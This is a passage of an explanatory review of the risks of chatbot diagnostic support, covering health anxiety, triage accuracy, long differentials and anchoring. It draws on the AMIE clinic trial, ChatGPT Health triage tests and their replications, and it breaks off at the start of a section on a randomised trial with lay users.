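# Risks of diagnostic support from large language models: health anxiety, triage errors, long differentials and anchoring

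## What is diagnostic support from a chatbot, and what did supervising physicians fear?

A large language model (LLM) is a computer system that learns from large amounts of text and produces answers in ordinary language. Here, a chatbot means an LLM that people use in conversation. It provides diagnostic support when it helps work out what is wrong with someone. It asks about symptoms, suggests conditions that could explain them, and often advises how soon the person should see a doctor.

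Software that proposes diagnoses is much older than LLMs. Researchers built INTERNIST-I in the 1970s to reason about difficult cases in internal medicine, and later programs such as DXplain and Isabel turned a doctor's findings into a list of possible diseases. These programs did about as well as panels of experts but changed little in everyday care. LLMs differ because anyone can talk to one in their own words, without a doctor to enter the findings or read the result.

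### One patient with chest pain

Suppose a woman of 54 feels a tightness in her chest on a Sunday evening, after a weekend of moving boxes. Deciding how urgently she needs care is called triage. The resulting disposition is the level of care she should seek, such as staying at home, seeing a doctor within days, or going to an emergency department. Advising her to rest and ring the clinic on Monday would be under-triage if she is having a heart attack, and sending her to hospital would be over-triage if she has only strained a muscle. With chest pain, under-triage can kill her, while over-triage means a lost night and perhaps a large bill, so doctors tolerate a fair amount of over-triage.

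She also needs an explanation. A differential diagnosis, or differential, is the ranked list of conditions that could explain her symptoms. Hers might include a strained muscle, acid reflux, a panic attack, angina (pain from a heart muscle short of blood), a heart attack and a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung). A list of two conditions could easily leave out the clot, while a list of fifteen will probably include it but be too long for her or a hurried doctor to tell which conditions to test for.

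Now suppose that she mentions the boxes first, and muscle strain goes to the top of the list. Ten minutes later she adds that the tightness comes on when she climbs stairs and fades when she stops, a typical pattern for angina. Anchoring means giving too much weight to early information or an early hypothesis, and revising too little when new evidence arrives. The chatbot, the woman or the doctor who reads the chatbot's summary the next morning could anchor on muscle strain and keep it at the top. Doctors are also prone to automation bias, a related fault in which they accept a machine's suggestion over their own judgment or contrary evidence.

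The same woman might instead have had two heart examinations by cardiologists this year that found nothing wrong, yet still ask a chatbot about the same tightness every night. Persistent and excessive worry about having or getting a serious illness is called health anxiety. A chatbot over-validates it when it treats the fear as better founded than the evidence allows, or when its answers feed the repeated checking. Making a system more careful to avoid over-validation can make its triage worse, and vice versa. "Chest pain can be serious, so please get it checked" is good advice to the woman with the boxes but may be bad advice to the woman with two clear heart examinations, and a chatbot told only about the tightness cannot tell them apart.

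### Who uses chatbots for this, and how

How much harm these mistakes can do depends on who sees the chatbot's answer. In consumer use, the woman types her symptoms into a chatbot at home and acts on the reply, and nobody else reads it. In pre-visit use, a clinic asks her to talk to a chatbot before her appointment and sends the conversation to her doctor. In clinician use, her doctor describes the case to the chatbot and asks what else the pain could be, and she may never use the chatbot herself.

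Consumer use is by far the most visible. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), the July announcement of a feature that lets the chatbot draw on a user's medical records, says that more than 300 million people a week bring health-related questions to ChatGPT. In January, Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) cited an OpenAI report that put the daily figure at more than 40 million and health care's share of all messages at more than 5%. Both counts come from OpenAI, which sells ChatGPT, and both include many uses unrelated to diagnosis, such as exercise plans and questions about insurance.

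Surveys are a better guide to diagnostic use. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026. About a third (34%) used chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes. A quarter of all adults used them to figure out what was causing symptoms, and 15% used them to help decide whether to go to a doctor, which is a form of triage. Use was much more common among people under 30 (44%) than among those aged 65 and over (17%), although older people have more illness. Nearly all users found the information at least somewhat helpful, but this is weak evidence of quality, since people who are wrongly reassured may be just as satisfied, at least for a while, as those who are correctly reassured.

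*How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026) cites March 2026 figures from KFF, a US health-policy research organisation, showing that 32% of adults had asked AI for health information in the past year. In KFF polling, 58% of adults who had asked AI about their physical health in the past year said they later followed up with a doctor or other provider. But some people use the answer as a substitute. Gallup found that 14% of recent users had skipped a visit in the past 30 days because of an AI answer, and projected this to about 14 million US adults. In Britain, King's Health Partners (2026), with researchers at King's College London, found that 15% of the public had used a chatbot for health advice instead of contacting a family doctor or another National Health Service provider.

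Skipping a visit is not always harmful, because many complaints clear up without treatment. A chatbot that correctly tells someone with a cold to stay at home saves everybody time. The surveys cannot separate those cases from the dangerous ones, a few of which courts may have to examine. Tanatarova describes an under-triage claim that a Florida man filed against OpenAI in July 2026, alleging that he nearly died after a pulmonary embolism because ChatGPT's advice discouraged him from seeking treatment.

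Clinician use is harder to measure, because "AI" in a doctor's office covers everything from dictation to billing. In 2026 more than 80% of US physicians used AI professionally, according to the American Medical Association's survey report *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*. Only 17% used it for help with diagnosis, compared with 39% who used it for summaries of research and standards of care. In Britain, Research Live's *Seventh of the public using AI for health advice* reports that 8% of family doctors use AI in clinical decisions, while members of the public guessed 39% on average. So patients who bring a chatbot's advice to their doctor may well assume that the doctor will use AI to check it, when usually the doctor won't.

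Pre-visit use is the least common of these arrangements, and it is where physicians have watched a diagnostic chatbot most closely.

### The trial at Beth Israel Deaconess

Between April and November 2025, patients of a primary care clinic at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a teaching hospital in Boston, talked to a Google research chatbot called AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) before seeing their doctor. Google and the hospital ran the trial, and Google's parent company paid for it. Earlier tests of AMIE used simulated cases and actors playing patients. In *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*, Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026) present the trial as Google's first step beyond these simulations.

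AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first 50 conversations. When it became too slow, the team switched to the lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash, expecting little loss of quality. The results therefore come from two 2025 models, each used in about half of the conversations.

The patients had booked "urgent care" visits, the clinic's term for short-notice appointments for new complaints that are not emergencies. Up to five days before the visit, each patient chatted with AMIE by text on a laptop or desktop computer while sharing the screen with a physician over a video call. The physician followed the whole conversation with camera and microphone off. AMIE asked about the main complaint, past illnesses, medicines and so on, then named some possible diagnoses, which it presented as topics to raise with the doctor. The clinician received a transcript and a summary. AMIE also drew up a plan for tests and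 treatment, but the team kept it for research and did not show it to patients or clinicians.

The trial began with ten patients, then paused as planned while hospital staff read every transcript. They saw no reason to change the protocol. In the end, 114 patients started a conversation, 100 completed one, and 98 of those went on to their appointment. Most of the 14 who dropped out had technical trouble. Two left because the conversation turned to topics the trial excluded, pregnancy in one case and mental health in the other. In both cases, the reason for the visit in the clinic's records did not match what the patient wanted to discuss.

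The supervising physician had to stop a chat if any of four things happened:

- there was immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or somebody else;
- the patient showed significant emotional distress because of the conversation with the AI;
- the supervisor saw a potential for clinical harm in what AMIE or the patient had written;
- the patient asked to end the session.

No supervisor stopped any of the 100 chats, which is a good result for a system that gives possible diagnoses directly to patients. Clinicians who had been able to look at AMIE's material before the visit completed 44 surveys, rating it helpful in three-quarters of them and somewhat harmful in one. AMIE's differentials contained the eventual diagnosis in 88 of 98 cases.

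Still, stopping a chat is a drastic step, and a supervisor had no reason to take it just because AMIE's list seemed too long or its tone a little too sympathetic. Also, 100 conversations are too few to rule out an uncommon fault.

The three milder interventions, in which a supervisor added or corrected something, are more informative. In the first, the supervisor asked further questions and ruled out a possible emergency. In the second, the supervisor explained when the patient should seek emergency care. In the third, the supervisor corrected AMIE, which had mistaken a past operation for an upcoming one. It is unclear whether AMIE had made a mistake in the first two conversations or the physicians were just being careful. But two of the three interventions concerned urgency, even though the clinic had already tried to exclude urgent cases from this group of patients.

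### What the supervisors said afterwards

After the trial, the researchers invited all seven supervisors to an interview, and five accepted. Their comments were mostly favourable. They found AMIE thorough and its follow-up questions sensible, and they generally agreed with its reading of the case. They also thought it was good at steering a rambling story back to the clinical details. They compared it to a resident (a qualified doctor still in specialist training) and said it worked best under clear supervision.

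The supervising physicians worried about the accuracy of triage in urgent cases, the risk of over-validating health anxiety, and broad differentials in complex cases. They also cautioned against diagnostic anchoring and overreliance on the system by patients or clinicians.

The supervisors' four concerns are predictions by physicians who had watched AMIE work for months and who know how similar mistakes happen among their colleagues. The investigators introduce the first three as "hypothetical issues", and the caution about anchoring also reads as a warning, since they link none of the four to a particular conversation. They do not report how many of the five supervisors raised each concern. The interviews are therefore not evidence that AMIE misjudged urgency or made anyone more anxious. One concern had some support in the data, because AMIE's differentials did tend to be longer than the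 doctors' own. Because of its design, the trial could neither confirm nor dismiss the other three.

The study could not show whether AMIE recognises emergencies during triage, because staff had screened out patients who needed emergency care and none of those who took part went on to an emergency department. The woman with the tight chest would probably have been screened out before reaching the chat. The investigators say that AMIE's handling of such a patient in real life remains unstudied.

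Health anxiety is a less clear-cut case. The trial excluded people whose main complaint concerned mental health, but people with health anxiety usually complain about their heart or stomach, so a few may have taken part unnoticed. The trial did not measure health anxiety, and the rule about emotional distress would not have helped much either, because over-validation tends to feel pleasant at the time. Any harm comes later, when the worry returns and the person asks again, and the trial covered only one conversation per patient. In interviews with 20 of the patients, many praised AMIE as empathetic and said that it made them feel understood and validated. This praise could reflect good care, but an anxious person whom a chatbot had over-validated would probably say much the same.

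The patients also knew that a physician was reading along, and the investigators think this probably kept them from challenging AMIE with things they had found on the internet. People are less restrained at home, where no physician is watching.

The concern about long lists was about complex cases, and the trial contained few of those. People who book an urgent care visit usually have one main complaint explained by one diagnosis. Participants also needed a laptop or desktop computer, which is probably one reason they were younger than the clinic's usual urgent care patients, more than half of whom were over 60. A differential is most likely to become long for an older patient with several illnesses and ten medicines.

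The lack of a control group matters most for anchoring. Every clinician in the trial was due to receive AMIE's transcript, and no comparison group saw similar patients without it. In 57% of the 44 surveys just mentioned, the clinician thought the chat had definitely or probably changed what they did during the visit. Without a comparison, we can't tell whether the chat alerted clinicians to something they would have missed or fixed their attention on the wrong idea.

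The same gap affects the measure of accuracy. The researchers scored AMIE against a reference standard set by three physicians, who read each patient's records eight weeks after the visit without seeing AMIE's output. But the doctors who wrote those records may well have seen it, and in 52 of the 98 cases the final diagnosis was not based on any diagnostic test. If AMIE suggested a plausible minor illness, the doctor accepted it, and the patient recovered from something else, the records would contain AMIE's wrong diagnosis and AMIE would be scored as correct. There is no sign that this happened, but the study's design could not have detected it. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam acknowledge that, without controlled comparisons, the study does not support quantitative claims about efficacy.

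### The doctors who saw calmer patients

However, the ten clinicians who had seen the most participants in the trial thought that patients who had talked to AMIE were less anxious because they understood their own situation better. In interviews with the researchers, they described patients who arrived organised, with a coherent story and their questions ready, unlike patients who look up their symptoms online and bring in scraps of information that do not fit together or do not apply to them.

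This is worth taking seriously because it has a plausible mechanism. A web search for chest pain returns the same frightening pages to everyone. A chatbot that asks about the boxes and the stairs can explain which of those pages apply, and the patient knows that a doctor will go through the answer with her in a few days. The appointment may limit her worry as much as the chatbot does. If so, the benefit would not carry over to consumer use, where there is often no appointment.

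The evidence that AMIE calms patients is about as thin as the evidence for the supervisors' fear. Ten clinicians gave their impressions of how their patients felt compared with other patients they remembered, and nobody measured anxiety before and after the chat. Both views could also be true, since a conversation with AMIE could calm most people before a visit and still worsen the worry of the few who cannot stop asking questions.

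Better evidence on pre-visit use will need a comparison group. Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* announces a larger study that has one, a randomised trial with the US healthcare provider Included Health. Google has also tested a version of AMIE that holds video consultations, again with actors as patients. The company still describes AMIE as a research system that needs more study before clinics deploy it.

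## How often do chatbots misjudge how urgent a case is?

The AMIE trial excluded emergencies, so the evidence on how chatbots handle them comes mostly from vignettes, which are written patient cases. Researchers give a chatbot a vignette and compare the level of care it advises with the level physicians set beforehand. This method puts no patient at risk, and researchers can give every model an identically worded case.

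Early results were poor. In *Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy of Ada Health and WebMD*, Fraser, Crossland and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT on the symptoms that 37 patients had entered into Ada, a conventional symptom checker, while waiting in a Rhode Island emergency department. In the judgement of emergency physicians who read the same entries, ChatGPT 3.5 gave unsafe advice in 41% of cases, ChatGPT 4.0 in 22% and Ada in 14%. Both versions of ChatGPT are now more than three years old.

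The figure people quote today comes from a test published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health feature, under-triaged 52% of emergencies. The count is correct, but it is a poor estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies. It comes from four vignettes, and a second team got rates between 17% and 50% when it tested other models on the same vignettes and changed how the models had to answer.

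### The ChatGPT Health test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026. Between 9 and 11 January, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues put 960 questions to it through its ordinary web page (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). It then ran on GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, in "thinking" mode.

The researchers, most of them at Mount Sinai in New York, wrote 30 scenarios from 21 areas of medicine. Each had a version with only symptoms and history and another that added measurements such as blood tests and vital signs, which made 60 vignettes. They then wrote 16 variants of every vignette. The patient was white or Black, a man or a woman, with or without an obstacle to care such as poor insurance, and with or without a remark from somebody else about how serious the symptoms were. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels:

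- A: monitor at home;
- B: make a routine appointment for some time in the coming weeks;
- C: see a doctor within 24–48 hours;
- D: leave for an emergency department at once.

Three physicians set the reference standard from published guidelines and agreed closely with one another. They gave half of the vignettes a single correct urgency level and accepted two neighbouring levels for the other half, which were borderline cases.

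Among the cases with one correct level, ChatGPT Health under-triaged emergencies in 33 of 64 responses and over-triaged non-urgent cases in 83 of 128. It did much better at the levels in between, with 93% correct at level B and 77% at level C. The errors at both ends were mostly small. All 33 under-triaged responses advised seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours, and no response to a non-urgent case advised going to an emergency department. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that very mild and very urgent cases are rare in the model's training text, which would pull its answers towards the middle, but they did not test this.

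The over-triage figure combines two versions of each case that had very different results. ChatGPT Health over-triaged 34% of non-urgent cases when the prompt included measurements and 95% when it did not. One vignette described a young man with a sore throat and a slight fever. When the prompt included a negative test for strep (a bacterial throat infection), the chatbot told him to stay at home all 16 times. Without the test, it sent him to a doctor 13 times out of 16. People at home rarely have test results, so the rate for them is probably closer to 95%. Measurements did not reduce under-triage of emergencies, which was 56% with them and 47% without, a difference that chance could easily explain.

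### Four vignettes, two conditions

The 64 emergency responses came from four vignettes with 16 variants each. The vignettes covered only asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors, and the other five came from the ketoacidosis vignette that included laboratory results. When the same patient gave only his symptoms, ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department every time.

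So the test is convincing evidence that ChatGPT Health misjudged one asthma attack, but much weaker evidence about emergencies in general. A reviewer made a similar point in the journal's *Peer Review File*, writing that the model "isn't truly being stress tested 960 times" because the variants hardly changed the answers. Ramaswamy and colleagues accepted that the emergency sample was small but replied that the failures were unambiguous and could seriously harm a patient.

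The researchers also tested four textbook emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), meningitis and aortic dissection (a tear in the wall of the body's main artery). ChatGPT Health got all 128 responses right. Adding these to the original 64 would lower the under-triage rate from 52% to 17%. Both rates depend on which emergencies the researchers chose, so neither is the true rate. The researchers ran the extra tests on 27 January, by which time OpenAI may have changed the model.

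ChatGPT Health's explanations suggest why it caught a stroke and missed the asthma attack. The asthma patient was a 36-year-old man who had used his rescue inhaler four times without relief. In one version of the case, his blood contained slightly too much carbon dioxide. People having an asthma attack usually breathe fast and clear carbon dioxide well, so a raised level can mean that the patient is tiring and will soon be unable to breathe adequately. ChatGPT Health called the raised level "an early sign you're not ventilating well", but discounted it on the grounds that the findings "don't prove immediate respiratory failure" and that the man was "still speaking in full sentences". In the ketoacidosis case, it named the right condition but called it early or mild, and described some of the other blood results as reassuring.

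Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that the model recognises emergencies that are obvious from the start but is less reliable when the danger lies in how the illness will progress. Girish Nadkarni, the senior author, told Michigan Public (*ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, 2026) that the difficult cases had an "element of time". This interpretation fits the model's answers, but a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its choice. Two conditions are also too few to establish a pattern.

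### Reassuring friends and a missing banner

The remarks from other people affected ChatGPT Health's advice in borderline cases. Some were falsely reassuring ("My friend said it's nothing serious") and others falsely alarming. The advice changed in 3.3% of borderline responses without such a remark and in 13.3% with one. The abstract describes a shift towards less urgent care when family or friends played symptoms down, but only 21 of the 40 shifts were in that direction, and 30 of the 32 shifts that followed a remark stayed within the range that the physicians accepted. In cases with one correct answer, the remarks had no significant effect on under-triage.

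Obstacles to care also had no significant effect. ChatGPT Health under-triaged Black patients in 17.0% of cases and white patients in 14.3%, but this difference is inconclusive because the data are compatible with anything from a clear disadvantage to a clear advantage for Black patients.

The researchers also looked at suicide risk. OpenAI designed ChatGPT Health to show a banner linking to 988, the US suicide and crisis line, when a user seems to be in danger. The researchers tested seven scenarios about suicidal thoughts, each with and without measurements. In ten of the 14 vignettes, the banner never appeared. One scenario described a 27-year-old man who had thought about an overdose. The banner appeared all 16 times when the prompt contained only his symptoms, but never when it also contained normal blood results, which have no bearing on suicide risk.

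In Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), Nadkarni called the alerts "inverted relative to clinical risk". Some results support this. In three scenarios the patient had a method in mind, and only one of their six vignettes triggered the banner, while a patient with no method in mind got it in 23 of 32 responses. But the researchers told the reviewer that they had found no systematic relationship between the banner and clinical severity, so "erratic" seems fairer than "inverted". The chatbot could also respond to the danger without showing the banner. In every response it advised the 27-year-old man to see a doctor within 24–48 hours, which the physicians considered acceptable. Still, a crisis warning that disappears because of a normal blood test is a serious fault in a health product.

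### What OpenAI replied

OpenAI objected to how the researchers asked their questions. Its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study did not match how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold and was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to eWeek's *Would ChatGPT Health Recognize Your Medical Emergency?*, the company also said the tool was meant for conversations with follow-up questions, and that it was still limiting access while it worked on safety. Mount Sinai's researchers say they plan to test updated versions.

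A peer reviewer had already raised the objection about format and suggested letting the model answer freely. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that single-letter answers make the results reproducible. They also argued that their vignettes were, if anything, too easy, because real patients leave things out, and a chatbot that misses emergencies in clear and complete descriptions is unlikely to do better with vague ones. Their point about vague descriptions is reasonable as far as missing facts go, but it leaves open whether having to choose a letter changes the advice.

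### The same cases in four formats

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether the format of an evaluation affects how often a chatbot fails at triage. Unlike most patients' messages, the original prompt told ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message, to give one letter and a confidence score, and to choose even if it would normally ask a question first.

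The team tested GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro on the 60 vignettes in their plainest variant, with no remark from a friend and no obstacle to care. Each model saw every case in four formats. The first was the original prompt, unchanged. The second kept the wording of the case but dropped the instructions about the answer, so the model replied in prose. The third presented the same facts as a patient might type them and also let the model reply in prose. The fourth used this rewritten case but required a single-letter answer. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which were also among the models tested, then judged which of the four levels of care each prose answer recommended.

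The format made little difference over all 60 vignettes. The models chose an acceptable level in 82% of responses with the original prompt, 79% with the rewritten case and a prose answer, and 84% with the rewritten case and a letter. ChatGPT Health had scored 80% on the same variants. But the format made a large difference on the four emergency vignettes. The table shows how many answers recommended the emergency department, with two numbers where the judges disagreed.

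| Emergency vignette | Original prompt | Original wording, prose answer | Patient's wording, prose answer | Patient's wording, one letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis with laboratory results | 12 of 12 | 6 of 6 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 12 of 12 | 1 or 5 of 6 | 3 or 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma with measurements | 12 of 12 | 5 or 6 of 6 | 7 or 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
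| Asthma, symptoms only | 4 of 12 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Under-triage rate | 17% | 35% | 50% | 21% |

All the prose answers that counted as under-triage were classified as "see a doctor within 24–48 hours", but most of them advised faster care than that, so they were less dangerous than the classification implies. For ketoacidosis without laboratory results, the models typically wrote that this looked like ketoacidosis and told the patient to check his glucose and ketones (acids that build up when insulin runs short) at once and to be seen that day. They told him to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or he could not check them. For the asthma attack, they advised care within hours, at an urgent care clinic or an emergency department.

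The scale has no level for "today", and the judges were told to score the main recommendation and ignore any conditions. They therefore scored "be seen today, and go to the emergency department if your ketones are high" as level C, one level too low. When the same models had to answer the same ketoacidosis message with a letter, they chose the emergency department all 12 times.

The prose advice is probably good enough for a patient who owns a ketone meter and follows instructions, since he would test within minutes and go to hospital if the reading was high. A patient who takes in only "be seen today" and rings a clinic could lose several hours. One physician reviewed a sample of answers for the team, including only two from these vignettes, and judged both safe and same-day care appropriate.

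About 60% of the prose answers gave conditional advice of this kind, in which the decision depended on information the model did not yet have, and 37% asked the patient a direct question. A test with a single message ends before the patient can reply. *CARE-Bench* (2026), another test of triage by chatbots, argues that when a symptom is vague, the best first response may be a question and a brief precaution instead of a level of care. Tests with longer conversations are needed to measure how well models use the replies.

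### Is the asthma case an emergency?

The vignette describing asthma without measurements was the only one that most models got wrong in every format, and it accounted for all eight errors with the original prompt. Fraile Navarro and colleagues question whether the models or the reference standard were wrong. Their reviewing physician did not think "go to the emergency department now" was the only defensible advice for a man who can still speak in full sentences after four doses from his inhaler.

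If the physician is right, most of the main result no longer holds, because only five of the original 33 errors involved other cases. Ramaswamy and colleagues disagree, writing that no experienced clinician would delay in these cases. But part of their reason is the rising carbon dioxide, which the symptoms-only version does not mention. They made that version by removing the measurements from the full case and kept the label "emergency".

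The doubt about the label only partly excuses ChatGPT Health's answer. It chose "within 24–48 hours" from a list that used those exact words, and a man whose inhaler has stopped working should not wait two days, even if he could reasonably go to an urgent care clinic instead of a hospital. However, a reference standard is also a medical opinion. The reviewing physician took a second look at 15 difficult answers and chose a level outside the original reference range for nine of them.

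### What the replication leaves open

The paper has changed a good deal since its first version. Its title originally gave evaluation format, "not model capability", as the cause, and now reads "not only model capability". The first version contained only a smaller experiment, with 17 new scenarios that LLMs wrote under a physician's direction. Five models did better with natural messages than with the exam-style prompt (70% against 64%). The difference was largest for one asthma case. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 attempts when it had to pick a letter, and in all 25 when it could write freely. GPT-5.2 went from four to 25, while the two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

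The team first concluded that natural conversation restores triage accuracy. It withdrew that general claim after running the original vignettes, where prose answers were slightly worse than letter answers. Both experiments still show that the format can change the result a lot, but whether it helps or hurts depends on the case and the model.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues also did not test ChatGPT Health, which was not available in Australia, where they work. They tested general models through developer interfaces. OpenAI may add instructions and safeguards to a health product, so a good result for GPT-5.4 does not show that ChatGPT Health was safe. Because each format produced a new answer, the design cannot fully separate a change in the advice from a change in its scoring.

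The 17% and 52% figures are also not fully comparable, because the replication used one variant of each vignette and the original test used 16. On the four variants that both teams used, ChatGPT Health made one error (25%), but that result was lucky. For the patient with symptoms-only asthma, it correctly recommended the emergency department in just one of 16 variants, which happened to be the one used in the replication.

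The missing variants might have changed the results for the other models too. In a side experiment, the team ran all 16 variants of the two symptoms-only emergencies on two models. GPT-5.2 recommended the emergency department every time. For ketoacidosis, Claude Opus 4.6 recommended it in all eight variants without a remark from another person, but in only one of the eight that included such a remark. Ramaswamy and colleagues had found this weakness only in borderline cases, but a friend's opinion may also sway some models in a clear emergency.

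The team also tried to reduce these errors with a long instruction that told the model to reason like an experienced clinician and to separate how serious a condition is from how soon the patient needs care. With it, GPT-5.3 Instant chose an acceptable level in 90% of cases, compared with 74% when it answered in prose without the instruction. But the instruction also made the model pick one of four levels, and simply asking for a letter had already raised its score to 87%. Compared with asking for a letter, the instruction helped GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 by about three points each and made the other four models worse. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 82% to 67%. These are single runs on 60 cases, so the small differences may be noise, but an instruction that works for one model needs a new test before anyone uses it with another.

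### Results on newer models

Several teams have since tested newer models on other kinds of cases. In March 2026, *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 112 psychiatric vignettes. In July, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) asked three chatbots 150 questions about breathing and the lungs. On 15 August, *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gave 50 urological cases in Chinese to six models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and the Chinese models Kimi 3.0 and Qwen 3.8-MAX.

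| Cases and date | Under-triage of emergencies | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric, March 2026 | 5.5% across 15 chatbots | 97% of all errors were towards more urgent care |
| Respiratory, July 2026 | ChatGPT-5.5: 8%; Gemini 3.5 Flash: 16%; Grok 4.1: 22% | 5%, 7% and 7% of all answers |
| Urological, August 2026 | Four models: 0%; Kimi 3.0: 1%; Claude Opus 4.8: 7% | 0–4% of non-emergencies sent to the emergency department |

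The respiratory test comes closest to how consumers use chatbots. Two-thirds of its questions came from enquiries that patients had posted publicly, and the researchers typed them into the chatbots' ordinary websites, asking only for a clear and concise answer. Respiratory physicians then scored the written answers without knowing which chatbot had produced each one, using a five-level scale that included a level for same-day care.

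The researchers sensibly scored only the advice that applied to the symptoms in the question and ignored any that depended on symptoms the patient had not mentioned. A chatbot therefore got no credit for telling a breathless patient to call an ambulance if he began to cough up blood.

The three chatbots underestimated the urgency in 23 of their 150 answers to high-risk questions. Fourteen of these answers advised same-day care, one level too low on the scale. The other nine were more serious errors, advising a wait of at least a day for something that needed an ambulance or an emergency department immediately.

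The test had only 50 high-risk questions, so 8% for ChatGPT-5.5 is four answers and 22% for Grok 4.1 is eleven. The published counts are also slightly inconsistent. No advice can be too urgent for an emergency, so any high-risk answer that was neither acceptable nor under-triaged must have lacked a recommendation. By that count, ChatGPT-5.5 gave four such answers, but the paper lists only two in the whole test. The rates are therefore best read as approximate.

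About ten days later, Xiao and colleagues asked every question again in a new conversation. ChatGPT-5.5's advice was clinically consistent with its first answer in 94% of cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash's in 89% and Grok 4.1's in 85%. Large changes in urgency, such as from emergency care to routine care, were rare, occurring in two of 150 cases for ChatGPT-5.5 and eight for Grok 4.1. Some of these changes may come from updates that the researchers could not see.

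The chatbots missed a smaller share of emergencies in the psychiatric test, but their reasoning followed a similar pattern. In all 23 missed emergencies, they advised seeking care within 24–48 hours. They often acknowledged that the patient was deteriorating badly but recommended less urgent care because there was no active suicidal intent or violence. This resembles the case of the asthma patient who could still speak in full sentences, and it makes the explanation Ramaswamy and colleagues proposed more plausible. The chatbots also rated their confidence as high in all 23 cases, so a user could not have spotted the errors from those ratings.

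The chatbots were far too cautious in less urgent psychiatric cases, choosing the right level in only 20% of those that called for an assessment within a week. Two clinicians rating the same vignette chose the same level only 63% of the time, so some of the chatbots' apparent errors are probably disagreements of this kind. The test also gave the chatbots more information than most people in a crisis would write, since each message contained every relevant fact and typically ran to more than 500 words.

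Weilnhammer and colleagues compared older and newer members of four model families and found that the newer ones were not reliably better at catching psychiatric emergencies. The share of emergencies caught rose by seven percentage points for Claude Sonnet and four for Grok, did not change for GPT-5, and fell by four for Gemini Pro, even though its overall accuracy improved by 25 points. Each chatbot was tested on 28 emergencies, so four points is a single vignette, and these changes mean little by themselves. But they are a good reason not to assume that a chatbot with better overall accuracy will miss fewer emergencies.

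The urological results look best, partly because the task was easier. Cai and colleagues used only three levels of urgency: emergency department, routine clinic and home. Advice to go to the emergency department "as soon as possible" counted as correct, so slightly underestimating the urgency was less likely to count as an error. Half of the cases were emergencies, and the researchers point out that a chatbot that sent everyone to hospital would have identified all of these but misjudged every other case. The models did much better than that, but they had trouble deciding who could stay at home, recognising between 52% and 88% of those cases depending on the model. Advice could also be unsafe even when the level of urgency was right. About 3% of all answers contained a dangerous error, such as a self-care instruction that might injure the patient.

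Smaller tests also give mixed results. *The Potential of Large Language Models in Gynecologic Oncology Telephone Triage* reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and OpenEvidence, a chatbot for clinicians, recognised all of the most urgent calls from cancer patients. In milder cases, ChatGPT and OpenEvidence over-triaged more often than they under-triaged. But *Large language models for late-life depression* reports that all three chatbots studied under-triaged more often than they over-triaged. ChatGPT under-triaged in 10% of its answers, Gemini in 16% and the Chinese chatbot Doubao in 22%.

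In tests on complete written cases, newer models under-triaged between zero and about a fifth of emergencies, usually by one level. Much of that range probably comes from differences between the cases. GPT-5-mini, a small model from the beginning of the period, was always right about stroke and meningitis but nearly always wrong about one man's asthma. A low error rate on textbook emergencies is therefore weak evidence of how a chatbot would handle an illness that is still getting worse.

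## What changes when real patients describe their own symptoms?

Physicians write most vignettes and include the facts they know matter. A patient has to decide what to mention, make sense of the reply and act on it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a 2026 randomised trial by Bean, Payne and colleagues, measured how much accuracy is lost in these steps. Chatbots given the whole case named a relevant condition about 95% of the time, but people using the same chatbots did so at most 34.5% of the time.

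### The trial

The 1,298 participants were adults living in the UK, and each imagined having a health problem at home. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain), and revised them until all three agreed on the right level of care. The five levels were self-care, a routine appointment with a family doctor, urgent primary care, an emergency department and an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain each scenario, and any condition on their combined list counted as relevant.

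The scenarios also described the person's work, habits and medical history, so participants had to work out which details mattered. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or whatever they would normally use at home. Most people in the last group, the controls, used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Participants then chose a level of care and named the conditions behind their choice. Each group produced 600 answers.

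| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
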